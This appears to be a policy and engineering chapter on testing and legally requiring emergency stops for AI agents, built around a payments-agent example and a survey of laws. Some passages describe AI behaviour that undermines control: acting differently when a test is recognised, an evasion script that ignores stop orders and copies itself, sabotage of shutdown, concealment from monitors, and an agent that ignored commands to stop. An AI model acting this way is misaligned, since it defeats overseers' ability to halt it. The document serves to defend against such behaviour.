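Some failures are obvious at once, but a shutdown valve can rust open without anyone noticing. A proof test is a periodic test that looks for hidden failures like this. If a device has λ hidden dangerous failures an hour and staff test it every T hours, then:

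probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

The chance that the device fails between two tests is about λ × T, where λ is its failure rate and T is the time between tests. A failure is equally likely to happen early or late in that time, so on average it stays hidden for half the time between tests.

If a device has 2 hidden dangerous failures per million hours and staff test it yearly (every 8,760 hours), the probability that it fails when needed is about 0.0088, which is level 2. Testing the same device monthly lowers the probability to about 0.0007, which is level 3, because staff find failures sooner.

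Most of these tests will find no fault. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* calculates that, at the same failure rate, a device will pass about 56 yearly tests on average before it fails one. We should therefore expect 20 passes in a row from a device that still needs testing, so such a run isn't a good reason to cut the tests.

The formula assumes that the test finds every hidden failure. In an example from the 61508 Association, opening and closing a shutdown valve and inspecting it reveals 85 per cent of its failures, but misses internal leaks. If staff check our device with a test that misses 15 per cent of failures, and replace the device after ten years, its probability of failure on demand is about 0.021 with yearly tests and 0.014 with monthly ones, which are both only level 1. Testing more often barely helps with faults that the test can't find. A test of the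 payments agent that only checks whether the screen shows "paused" has the same weakness, because payments might still be going out.

Few fixed rules say how often a stop must be tested. *Emergency Stop Proof Test*, an observatory's test plan, uses one from ISO 14119, the standard for devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard. Where such a device needs a manual test, it must be tested at least once a month for level 3 and once a year for level 2. The plan notes that US workplace rules do not formally require periodic checks of emergency stops. Universal Robots' *Functional and Safety Inspection* recommends testing its robots' safety functions every month.

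ISO 14119 also recommends that a machine stop if staff skip a test or the test fails. The same rule would be easy to apply to the payments agent, because its gateway could stop renewing the agent's permit when a test is overdue.

### Two stops that fail together

A second stop seems an easy way to improve reliability. Suppose a company has two of the devices described above, tests both yearly and needs only one of them to work. If they fail independently, the probability that neither works is about 0.0001. But some causes, such as a power cut, can disable both. If β is the share of failures that have a common cause, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give this approximation:

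probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β) × λ × T)² ÷ 3 + β × λ × T ÷ 2

The first part covers separate failures and the second covers common causes. If β is 10 per cent, the probability of failure is about 0.00096, nearly ten times that for independent devices, and common causes account for about nine-tenths of it. A third identical device would reduce the probability only to about 0.00088.

Stops are more likely to fail together if they share software, staff, procedures or a location. The payments agent's pause button and its automatic pause both run on the gateway, so one bug could disable both. A phone call to the bank is a better backup, as long as staff can find the number when the company's network is down.

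Some shared causes are hard to find by reviewing documents. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. An assessor of an AI system can similarly disconnect the login service, the messaging system or the cloud provider and see which stops still work.

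### How many drills are enough

In a drill, someone triggers the stop and checks the result. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a stop works at least 99 per cent of the time, a company needs 299 drills without a failure. If the stop failed once in 100 attempts, 299 successes in a row would happen by luck just under 5 per cent of the time. A company that wants to allow for one failure must plan 473 drills from the start, because adding drills after a bad result makes the test too easy to pass.

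Higher levels need many more drills. Ladkin and Littlewood put the number at about 3,000 for level 3 and 30,000 for level 4, at 95 per cent confidence. This is feasible for software in a simulator. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) report in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that the shutdown software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated demands. The tests were meant to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands.

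A false pause of the payments agent costs about €2,000, so 299 live drills could cost almost €600,000. The company should run most of them on a copy of the system that can't move real money. An automated series would take about five hours at one drill a minute.

Staff can't take part in hundreds of realistic drills. A monthly live drill would cost the company about €24,000 a year and provide only 12 results. If all 12 succeed, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

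1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 12) = 22 per cent

Even if a team passes every drill for a year, it may still fail one time in five. The drills are worth doing because they reveal particular problems, such as an expired login, but passing them is weak evidence of a high success rate.

The chance that the whole stop fails is roughly the sum of the chances that its parts fail. Suppose a stop relies on a monitor that misses 5 per cent of faults, a person who fails to respond to 10 per cent of alarms, and a gateway that fails 0.1 per cent of the time. The stop will fail about 15 per cent of the time, and a perfect gateway would hardly change that. A provider that advertises a level 3 stop may be describing only the gateway.

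### What to test

IEC 61508 sets conditions for drawing conclusions from tests like these. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the tests must match the demands that arise in real operation, one test must not affect the next, and the testers need a reliable way to detect every failure. Stopping an idle agent 299 times would not meet the first condition.

| Test | For the payments agent | Problem it can reveal |
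|---|---|---|
| Stop in mid-action | Pause after the bank receives a payment but before the log records it | The agent pays again when it resumes |
| Stop under load | Pause with a full queue and hundreds of alerts arriving | The stop order waits behind other work |
| Stop with the network down | Cut off the overseer's screen, then the program that renews the permit | The order never arrives, or the permit doesn't expire |
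| Stop at each halting place | Close the bank interface, revoke the credentials and shut down the server, in separate drills | The agent finds another route |
| Stop by the real staff at a bad hour | Raise an alarm without warning at 3 a.m. on a public holiday | Nobody answers, or the person on duty lacks access |
| Check afterwards | Ask the bank about payments until the last scheduled date has passed | A scheduled task or a second copy carries on |

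Other firms control some of the points where an AI system can be stopped. A company can't switch off its provider's servers for a drill, so it needs the provider's test results. But it can call the provider's emergency number and time how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

Testers should also measure the time to stop in each drill, recording detection, decision and halting separately. An average can hide the dangerous cases. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Positioning of safeguards* (2010), which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Safety of Machinery — Positioning of Safeguards* (2019), has a good rule for this. Testers trigger the stop at the moment that gives the longest stopping time, take at least ten measurements, and use the slowest time or the average plus three standard deviations, whichever is greater. They shouldn't discard an unusually slow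 result unless they can safely put it down to a measurement error. ISO withdrew the 2010 edition in November 2024, so a drafter should check the current text before citing it.

Suppose ten drills of the payments agent's pause take 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 25 seconds. The average is 7 seconds, which is within the 10-second limit in the agent's stop specification. But under the machine rule, the figure to use is about 26 seconds, so the pause fails. At 20 payments a minute, the agent could send about nine more in that time. Ten results are too few to show how often a slow stop happens, so the company should also record the times from its automated drills and report the whole distribution.

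### Where the method breaks

The formula λ × T ÷ 2 describes parts that wear out or break at random. Software doesn't wear out, and Bishop and Povyakalo point out that a sequence of inputs that makes a faulty program fail once will make it fail every time. If the gateway mishandles a stop order that arrives at midnight, a monthly test at noon will never find the fault, and a second copy of the gateway would fail in the same way. Even a second program by different developers may have the same weakness, for example because both teams worked from a flawed specification.

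IEC 61508 therefore recommends methods for developing software and does not require a numerical demonstration that the software is reliable. Ladkin and Littlewood think such a demonstration should be routine, but they warn against developers who just "put in the numbers" from past use. Millions of hours without a failure are good evidence only if future inputs follow the same pattern as past ones. In their example, a program has a maintenance mode that the supplier's records leave out. If a new customer's ordinary inputs include the combination that switches this mode on, the program will fail despite its excellent record.

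This is a serious problem for agents, because invoices and emails can contain almost anything. It is less serious for a small gateway that receives only a few kinds of request, which is another reason to keep the AI model out of the stop.

Updates cause a second problem because earlier drills tested the system as it was before the change. SEW-Eurodrive's *Maintaining the STO function*, a manual for motor drives, calls for testing the stop at least once a year and after every change to the safety system. For the payments agent, the company should repeat the full automated series of tests after a change to the gateway. A new model doesn't change the gateway's code, but it may try new routes or send requests in a different form, so the company should at least repeat the tests at each halting place. Providers therefore have to tell customers before changing a model.

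The third problem is that an AI system may behave differently if it recognises a test. An agent that stops promptly in an obvious drill might not do so during real work, which would break the condition that tests match real demands. More realistic drills should help, but it is hard to know when they are realistic enough. A better approach is to replace the model with a simple worst-case script that ignores the stop order, retries blocked payments, tries other tools and starts copies of itself. If the gateway still stops the script, the result doesn't depend on whether a model recognised the test. The script includes only the evasions testers thought of, so they should add new ones from incident reports.

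People recognise tests too. Staff who know that a drill is due on Monday will watch the screen more closely on Monday.

### Current guidance on AI and functional safety

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design safety functions. The payments gateway is like the second case, which is the easiest to test because the older methods still apply to the safety function. If an AI monitor decides when to stop the system, the first case applies, and the monitor's errors count as failures of the stop.

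TR 5469 contains no mandatory requirements, according to Nemko, a testing and certification company. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. BSI says the series also covers how security threats can affect safety. This matters for a stop because an attacker may try to block it. Another specification, TS 8200, includes a chapter on testing whether people can control an AI system.

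Until the TS 22440 requirements are final, a drafter can require the general method of IEC 61508 for the conventional parts of a stop. For the AI parts, asking for measured error rates is more honest than asking for an integrity level.

### Checklists and experiments with people

Integrity levels don't cover the overseer, so an assessor needs the checklists or experiments that Langer and colleagues compare. Their 2025 paper includes a sample checklist taken almost directly from the EU's AI Act, and the first three questions in the table are based on it.

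| Question | What a checklist can establish | What needs an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Can the overseer stop the system? | A stop button exists and the overseer has access to it | Whether they press it when they should |
| Do they understand the system's limits? | They completed a course | Whether they notice when the system is outside those limits |
| Are they aware of automation bias? | Someone told them about it | Whether they still accept wrong outputs |
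| Can they act in time? | The procedure sets a time limit | How long they take during a realistic shift |

A checklist is cheap, and an auditor can use the same one in many firms. But it may show that a firm has met the rule without showing that its oversight works. It is also hard to know how detailed it should be, since an auditor could also ask about the overseer's skills, the length of shifts and much else. An experiment measures what people do and can compare several designs to find the best. But it costs more, and a result from a hospital may not apply to a bank.

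Small experiments also produce imprecise estimates. The reviewer who missed 10 of 40 planted wrong payments has a measured miss rate of 25 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 13 and 41 per cent.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. The trained doctors who followed a chatbot's bad advice, for example, would have passed the question about training. It seems better to decide whether to run an experiment based on how serious the harm could be. If a firm relies on a person to prevent serious harm, it should have to test that person's performance even if the checklist finds no problems.

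The burden on small firms is a concern, and Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about compliance may discourage them from using AI at all. A provider could reduce this burden by running one large experiment on the stop screen that all its customers use. Each customer would then need only a few drills to check that its own staff can use the screen under local conditions.

### What an assessor should ask for

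An assessor should ask for evidence that someone outside the firm could check:

- the definition of the safe state and the time limit, with proof that the firm set both before testing
- the failure rate, test interval, test coverage and share of common-cause failures behind any claimed integrity level
- the result and stopping time of every drill, including failed and abandoned ones
- the assumptions behind the worst case, and who did the testing
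- records from an outside party, such as the bank, that show when activity ceased
- the version of each component in the drills, and every change since
- the rates at which overseers miss planted errors and reject correct outputs
- the halting places and conditions that nobody has tested, with reasons.

The assessor should also run an unannounced test, choosing when the overseers must stop the system and watching them do it. One success is weak evidence that the stop is reliable, but if the stop fails, the firm has to explain why its own drills missed the problem.

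## Writing the requirements into law and standards

An assessor can demand this evidence only if a law, standard or contract gives them a right to it. Few AI laws do, and the best-known provision on stopping AI systems leaves many details unspecified.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI safety components in products already subject to EU safety law, such as machinery. The table summarises the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

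| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | How to measure "effectively" |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | How much risk may remain |
| 14(3) | Measures suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in, specifies them for the deployer to carry out, or both | Who decides what is technically feasible to build in |
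| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | How quickly they should notice one |
| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | What to do if awareness doesn't prevent it |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | Which tools they need |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | What happens if the output has already taken effect |
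| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene, or use a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state | What the safe state is and how soon the system must reach it |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it | When EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control or asylum |

All the abilities in Article 14(4) apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility is necessary, since a stop button makes little sense for software that scores one loan application at a time. But the wording also lets a provider argue that a weak stop mechanism is good enough.

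Article 14 covers interruptibility and visibility but sets no delay or speed limit. The second check in 14(5) comes closest, because the deployer has to wait for it. The article probably wouldn't apply to the payments agent at all, since paying invoices isn't one of the listed uses.

### Logs, suspension and recall

Other articles of the Act require deployers to monitor the system while it is in use, assign people to oversee it, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for hiring tools, whose errors can take years to appear.

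A deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system may be risky even when staff follow the instructions. Perez points out that the provider writes those instructions, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find such risks. Perez proposes letting deployers see the provider's testing procedures. If a deployer submitted credible evidence, the authority would also have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

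The Act specifies in some detail who must notify whom, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. A provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two in a few other cases.

If a national authority finds that a system is risky, it can give the firm at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the firm doesn't, the authority can itself restrict or recall the system. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, but no authority has the power to operate the stop that Article 14 requires. Fifteen working days may be reasonable for a biased scoring tool, but it is far too long for an agent that is doing damage every minute.

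Under a separate power, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that other firms build into their products. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council delayed it in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the old timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

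The European Parliament and Council said they changed the Act partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. Their changes also narrow what counts as a safety component. AI that only optimises performance or adds convenience does not perform a safety function, even inside a regulated product. A drafter therefore shouldn't assume the Act covers every machine with AI in it.

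The main standard for Article 14 will be EN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) describes its planned contents, including how to build oversight into a system, what the deployer has to do, and what the instructions should include about overseers' skills. The standard was still under development in February 2026. Once the EU formally recognises it, a provider that follows it can presume it complies with the matching parts of the Act. Until then, any contract that cites the standard refers to a draft that may change.

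ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, is an international specification on whether people can control automated AI systems. It covers how to observe a system's state, transfer control, handle uncertainty during the transfer, and verify that all this works. Article 14 barely covers transferring control, which is often the hardest part. A technical specification has less standing than a full international standard. ISO reviews specifications every few years, so a rule that cites this one should name the edition.

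### How few AI laws require a stop

Perez examined forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those apply to systems in operation: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

The other four binding laws stop a service or someone's use of it. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made. The system keeps running for every other customer.

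The survey leaves out laws, such as vehicle codes, that cover older activities now involving AI, so it does not count California's power to bar Waymo's cars from freeways. A drafter should check the sector's existing laws before concluding that nobody can order a stop.

| Place | Who may halt a system or order a halt | When | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The overseer or deployer; a national authority can require a recall | The deployer must suspend use if it suspects a risk; the authority acts after an evaluation | No authority can order use of the built-in stop |
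| South Korea | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | Firms have no duty to build the shutdown function |
| Vietnam | The developer or provider; the competent authority | After a serious incident | For new systems, the authority has to wait for an incident |
| China | The provider; regulators | The provider must act on illegal content or, for human-like services, a major security threat; regulators act if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious | The rules cover content and services, and do not deal with agents that act elsewhere |

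South Korea has the best trigger for a shutdown, because an agency can request one before anyone is hurt and without proving that the firm broke a rule. The firm must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that firms build an emergency shutdown, so a firm may receive a request it can't carry out. No single agency is in charge. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a firm to end a violation after an investigation. It mentions emergency shutdowns only in a provision to fund research into how they might work.

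Vietnam's law most clearly divides the duties that follow a serious incident. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, while deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help with the repair. A good law could combine this division with South Korea's trigger. Vietnam's law has a similar trigger for systems that were already running when it took effect in March 2026. The authority can suspend them during a transition period of 12 to 18 months if it finds a risk of serious harm.

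China's 2026 rules for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, require a provider that limits or stops a service because of a major security threat to keep the relevant records. Most laws lack this sensible requirement. But the fines are small, at no more than 200,000 yuan even when the service has harmed someone's life or health.

### American laws and proposals

No American law on AI lets an authority stop a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, do require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Perez notes that neither law specifies what the authority should do next or gives it power to intervene.

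California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and every modified version they controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not cover the programs and accounts through which an agent acts, so a shutdown would not have stopped a payment already on its way to the bank.

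California's PAUSE Act, which did not become law, would have required companion chatbots to stop conversing with any user who credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator reviewed what the user had said, and the operator could not have described the pause as a punishment. Silence could frighten someone in distress, so a rule like this needs a short deadline for the moderator and an immediate route to a crisis line. Twelve states already require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires the conversation to stop.

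### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would go furthest. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would cover a firm that offers others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and brought in at least $500 million in the previous year.

The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives would require these firms to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend specific accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the system. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system or moving the work that depends on it to a backup.

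The department could order any proportionate action after a "covered incident", which means one of the following outside testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

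The firm would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this by audit or inspection. Perez found no other American proposal that requires firms to preserve the evidence. A firm could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail automatically if the department did not answer within five days. The firm could also go to a federal appeals court. Penalties would run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions.

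The bill has not passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in late November it was with the House Homeland Security Committee, and that Lieu wanted it to pass before the current Congress ends in January. If it doesn't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Lieu's position as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a Democratic-controlled House should help. President Trump could still veto it. Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) reports that he promised before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, although AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

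### The arguments over the bill

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, bases the case for the bill largely on the attack on Hugging Face. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, says that no law guarantees that the firms building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions. Perez's survey supports this for American law.

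Some critics see the bill as government overreach. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns in its headline that officials could shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the power, because the department would first have to find that an incident had occurred, and a court could review the order. But the definition of lost control is very broad and sets no minimum amount of harm, so read literally it could include an agent that reorganized the wrong folder. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting. Adding these and a harm threshold would answer much of the criticism without weakening the power in a real emergency.

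O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip, proposed by the government in the 1990s, whose keys officials could obtain. The comparison is partly apt, because anyone who hijacked a provider's kill switch could cut off thousands of organisations at once. However, the bill leaves the switch with providers, who can already turn off models that run on their own servers. The added danger seems to come mainly from forged shutdown orders, so it is essential to check that an order is genuine.

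A shutdown would also cause continuity problems for firms that depend on the model, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill requires the department to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure, but it doesn't guarantee a backup or a warning. Few providers will meet the revenue threshold, as TechTarget points out, so the law would affect most firms as customers. Some already ask for similar stop provisions in their contracts with AI vendors.

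The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it excludes testing and systems not offered to others, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test that used an unreleased model. The testing exemption covers red-teaming, which the bill defines as taking place in a controlled environment, and "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. A lawyer could argue that agents on the open internet were no longer in a test, but the undefined category might still cover them. A better exemption would end as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

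A second federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could limit what states do in the meantime. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. According to a summary one of its sponsors published in November, a revised version would instead keep state laws that protect people better, but the revised text has not appeared. Anyone drafting a state rule should check which version is current.

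### What scientists and developers have promised

Scientists and companies have also set out principles that no regulator enforces. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including Summer Yue, whose own agent had deleted her email despite her commands to stop. Interruptibility is the eighth of the Consensus's ten principles for managing agents, and auditability, legibility and human oversight are listed separately. The separation is useful because a firm can't claim to meet all four by adding a stop button. The Consensus also stresses that no single actor can make an agent reliable and secure, and that practice is much more mature for some principles than for others.

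The leading developers' safety policies say surprisingly little about stopping a model that is already in use. Perez compared four:

| Policy | What the company says it will do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Delay development and deployment in two of three scenarios about its competitors | A plan for a model already running |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable | A plan for a model already running |
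| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Halt development at a critical level of risk until it has specified suitable safeguards | A commitment to interrupt a deployed model |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) | Ensure that overseers understand how to interrupt a system | A duty to build the means of interrupting it |

Even a promise to halt development can cover less than it appears to. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated environments, but continued developing it.

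The companies may be able to do more than their policies describe. Anthropic withdrew two models from every user within hours, although its policy contains no plan for doing so. But a customer or regulator can't rely on an ability that the company has never promised to maintain.

### A device or a result

A rule can require a device, such as a stop button, or a result, such as halting new payments within 10 seconds of a stop order. An inspector can check for a button in a minute, but the button may do nothing useful, and the rule's wording can become outdated. Requiring a result allows for new designs and is closer to what people need, although someone has to test whether the system achieves it.

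The US Congress mostly specified a result for trains in 1893, when it required enough power brakes for the engineer to control the train's speed. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, specifies both procedures and a result. It requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. Even if nobody intervenes, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input.

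The main requirement for an AI system should probably be a result it must achieve. A few fixed features are also worth specifying, because tests can miss their absence. The most important is that the system can't change its own stop mechanism.

### One general rule or several

A general rule covers systems that no sector regulator oversees, such as AI agents that do office work. Sector rules can be much more exact, because a safe state for an insulin pump is very different from one for a bank. But too many separate rules create gaps and duplicate work.

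The EU is trying to combine general AI law with sector rules. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission can exempt a product from particular AI Act requirements if the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. This is sensible if the Commission compares how well the two sets of rules work in practice, not just whether both mention oversight. A general law can require AI systems to be stoppable, visible and slowed where errors are costly, and leave sector regulators to define the safe state, the maximum time and the minimum service people must still receive.

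### When several firms run one system

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider. The original provider must then give the new one information and reasonable technical access, but no longer has the provider's duties for that system. Perez objects that this can shift the duty to act onto the firm less able to stop the system. The Act also requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the help the provider needs to comply, but it doesn't specify what they owe each other when the system has to stop.

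Giving one firm the whole duty would make it clear whom to blame, but no single firm can halt every part of an agent. Perez would therefore have each firm maintain a stop for the part it controls, and require them all to follow a plan made before the system enters service. The plan should name one firm to coordinate the stop. For an office agent, this should usually be the deployer, who can best judge how a halt would affect the work.

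### A model clause

The clause below is short enough to adapt for a law, a standard or a contract. The numbers are illustrative.

| Proposed text | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|
| **Scope.** This rule applies to any AI system that can itself take an action whose harm would be serious and hard to undo, and to the uses listed in the schedule. | It covers office agents that a list of sectors would miss. The schedule adds systems that only advise, such as credit scoring. |
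| **Limits.** Before use, the deployer must define the safe state, the largest loss it will accept from one fault, and a maximum time to stop that keeps the loss within that limit. The regulator may set stricter limits. | An inspector can test a result, and firms stay free to choose the device. The regulator's power prevents a firm from accepting huge losses that fall on other people. |
| **Stop.** Each firm that controls part of the system must be able to halt that part within its share of the maximum time, by means the system cannot alter. Any authorised person may pause the system without giving reasons first. | The duty falls on whoever has the control. Staff hesitate less if they don't have to justify a pause. |
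| **Coordination.** These firms must agree in writing who halts what, in which order, and who confirms that the system has stopped. | The EU's AI Act requires no such agreement or confirmation. |
| **Fallback.** If a halt could endanger people, the deployer must have a tested fallback ready before use. | A ventilator or flight-control system can't simply switch off. |
| **Visibility.** The overseer must be able to see the system's mode and its current and next actions. People it deals with must be able to learn that it is an AI and reach a person who can correct errors. The deployer must keep a log that the system cannot alter for at least six months, or longer if errors take longer to appear. | Overseers, outsiders and investigators need different information. |
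| **Slowdown.** An action that is hard to undo and could exceed the accepted loss must wait long enough for someone to detect an error and cancel it. If it cannot wait, it needs separate approval or a limit on speed or value. No user may remove these limits alone. | The delay affects only dangerous actions, and urgent work still has a route. |
| **Testing.** The deployer must test the stop before use, after each relevant change and at least once a year, together with the people who will operate it. If a test fails or is overdue, the system must go to its safe state. | A broken stop can look like a working one, and a missed test then has an immediate consequence. |
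| **Public orders.** The regulator may order any of these firms to halt a named activity to prevent serious, imminent harm, including harm that a test causes to outsiders. The order must give reasons and conditions for restarting, and it lapses after 14 days unless the regulator renews it. | The regulator can act before the damage is done. The limits answer the charge of overreach, and the wording covers incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. |

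The scope is the part most likely to cause disputes, because "serious" means different things to a hospital and a shop. A regulator should publish examples of serious harm for each sector, with amounts for financial harm. It should also let small firms rely on a provider's test results for the parts of a system they didn't build.

A law also needs a penalty large enough to deter violations. A fixed daily fine is easy to apply, but $2 million a day would ruin a small deployer and barely affect a large provider. A fine set as a share of turnover, as in the EU, scales with the size of the firm.

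A company buying an AI system, such as a payments agent, can write every requirement except the public orders into its contract without waiting for legislation. It can also refuse to start using the system until the provider has shown that the stop function works.
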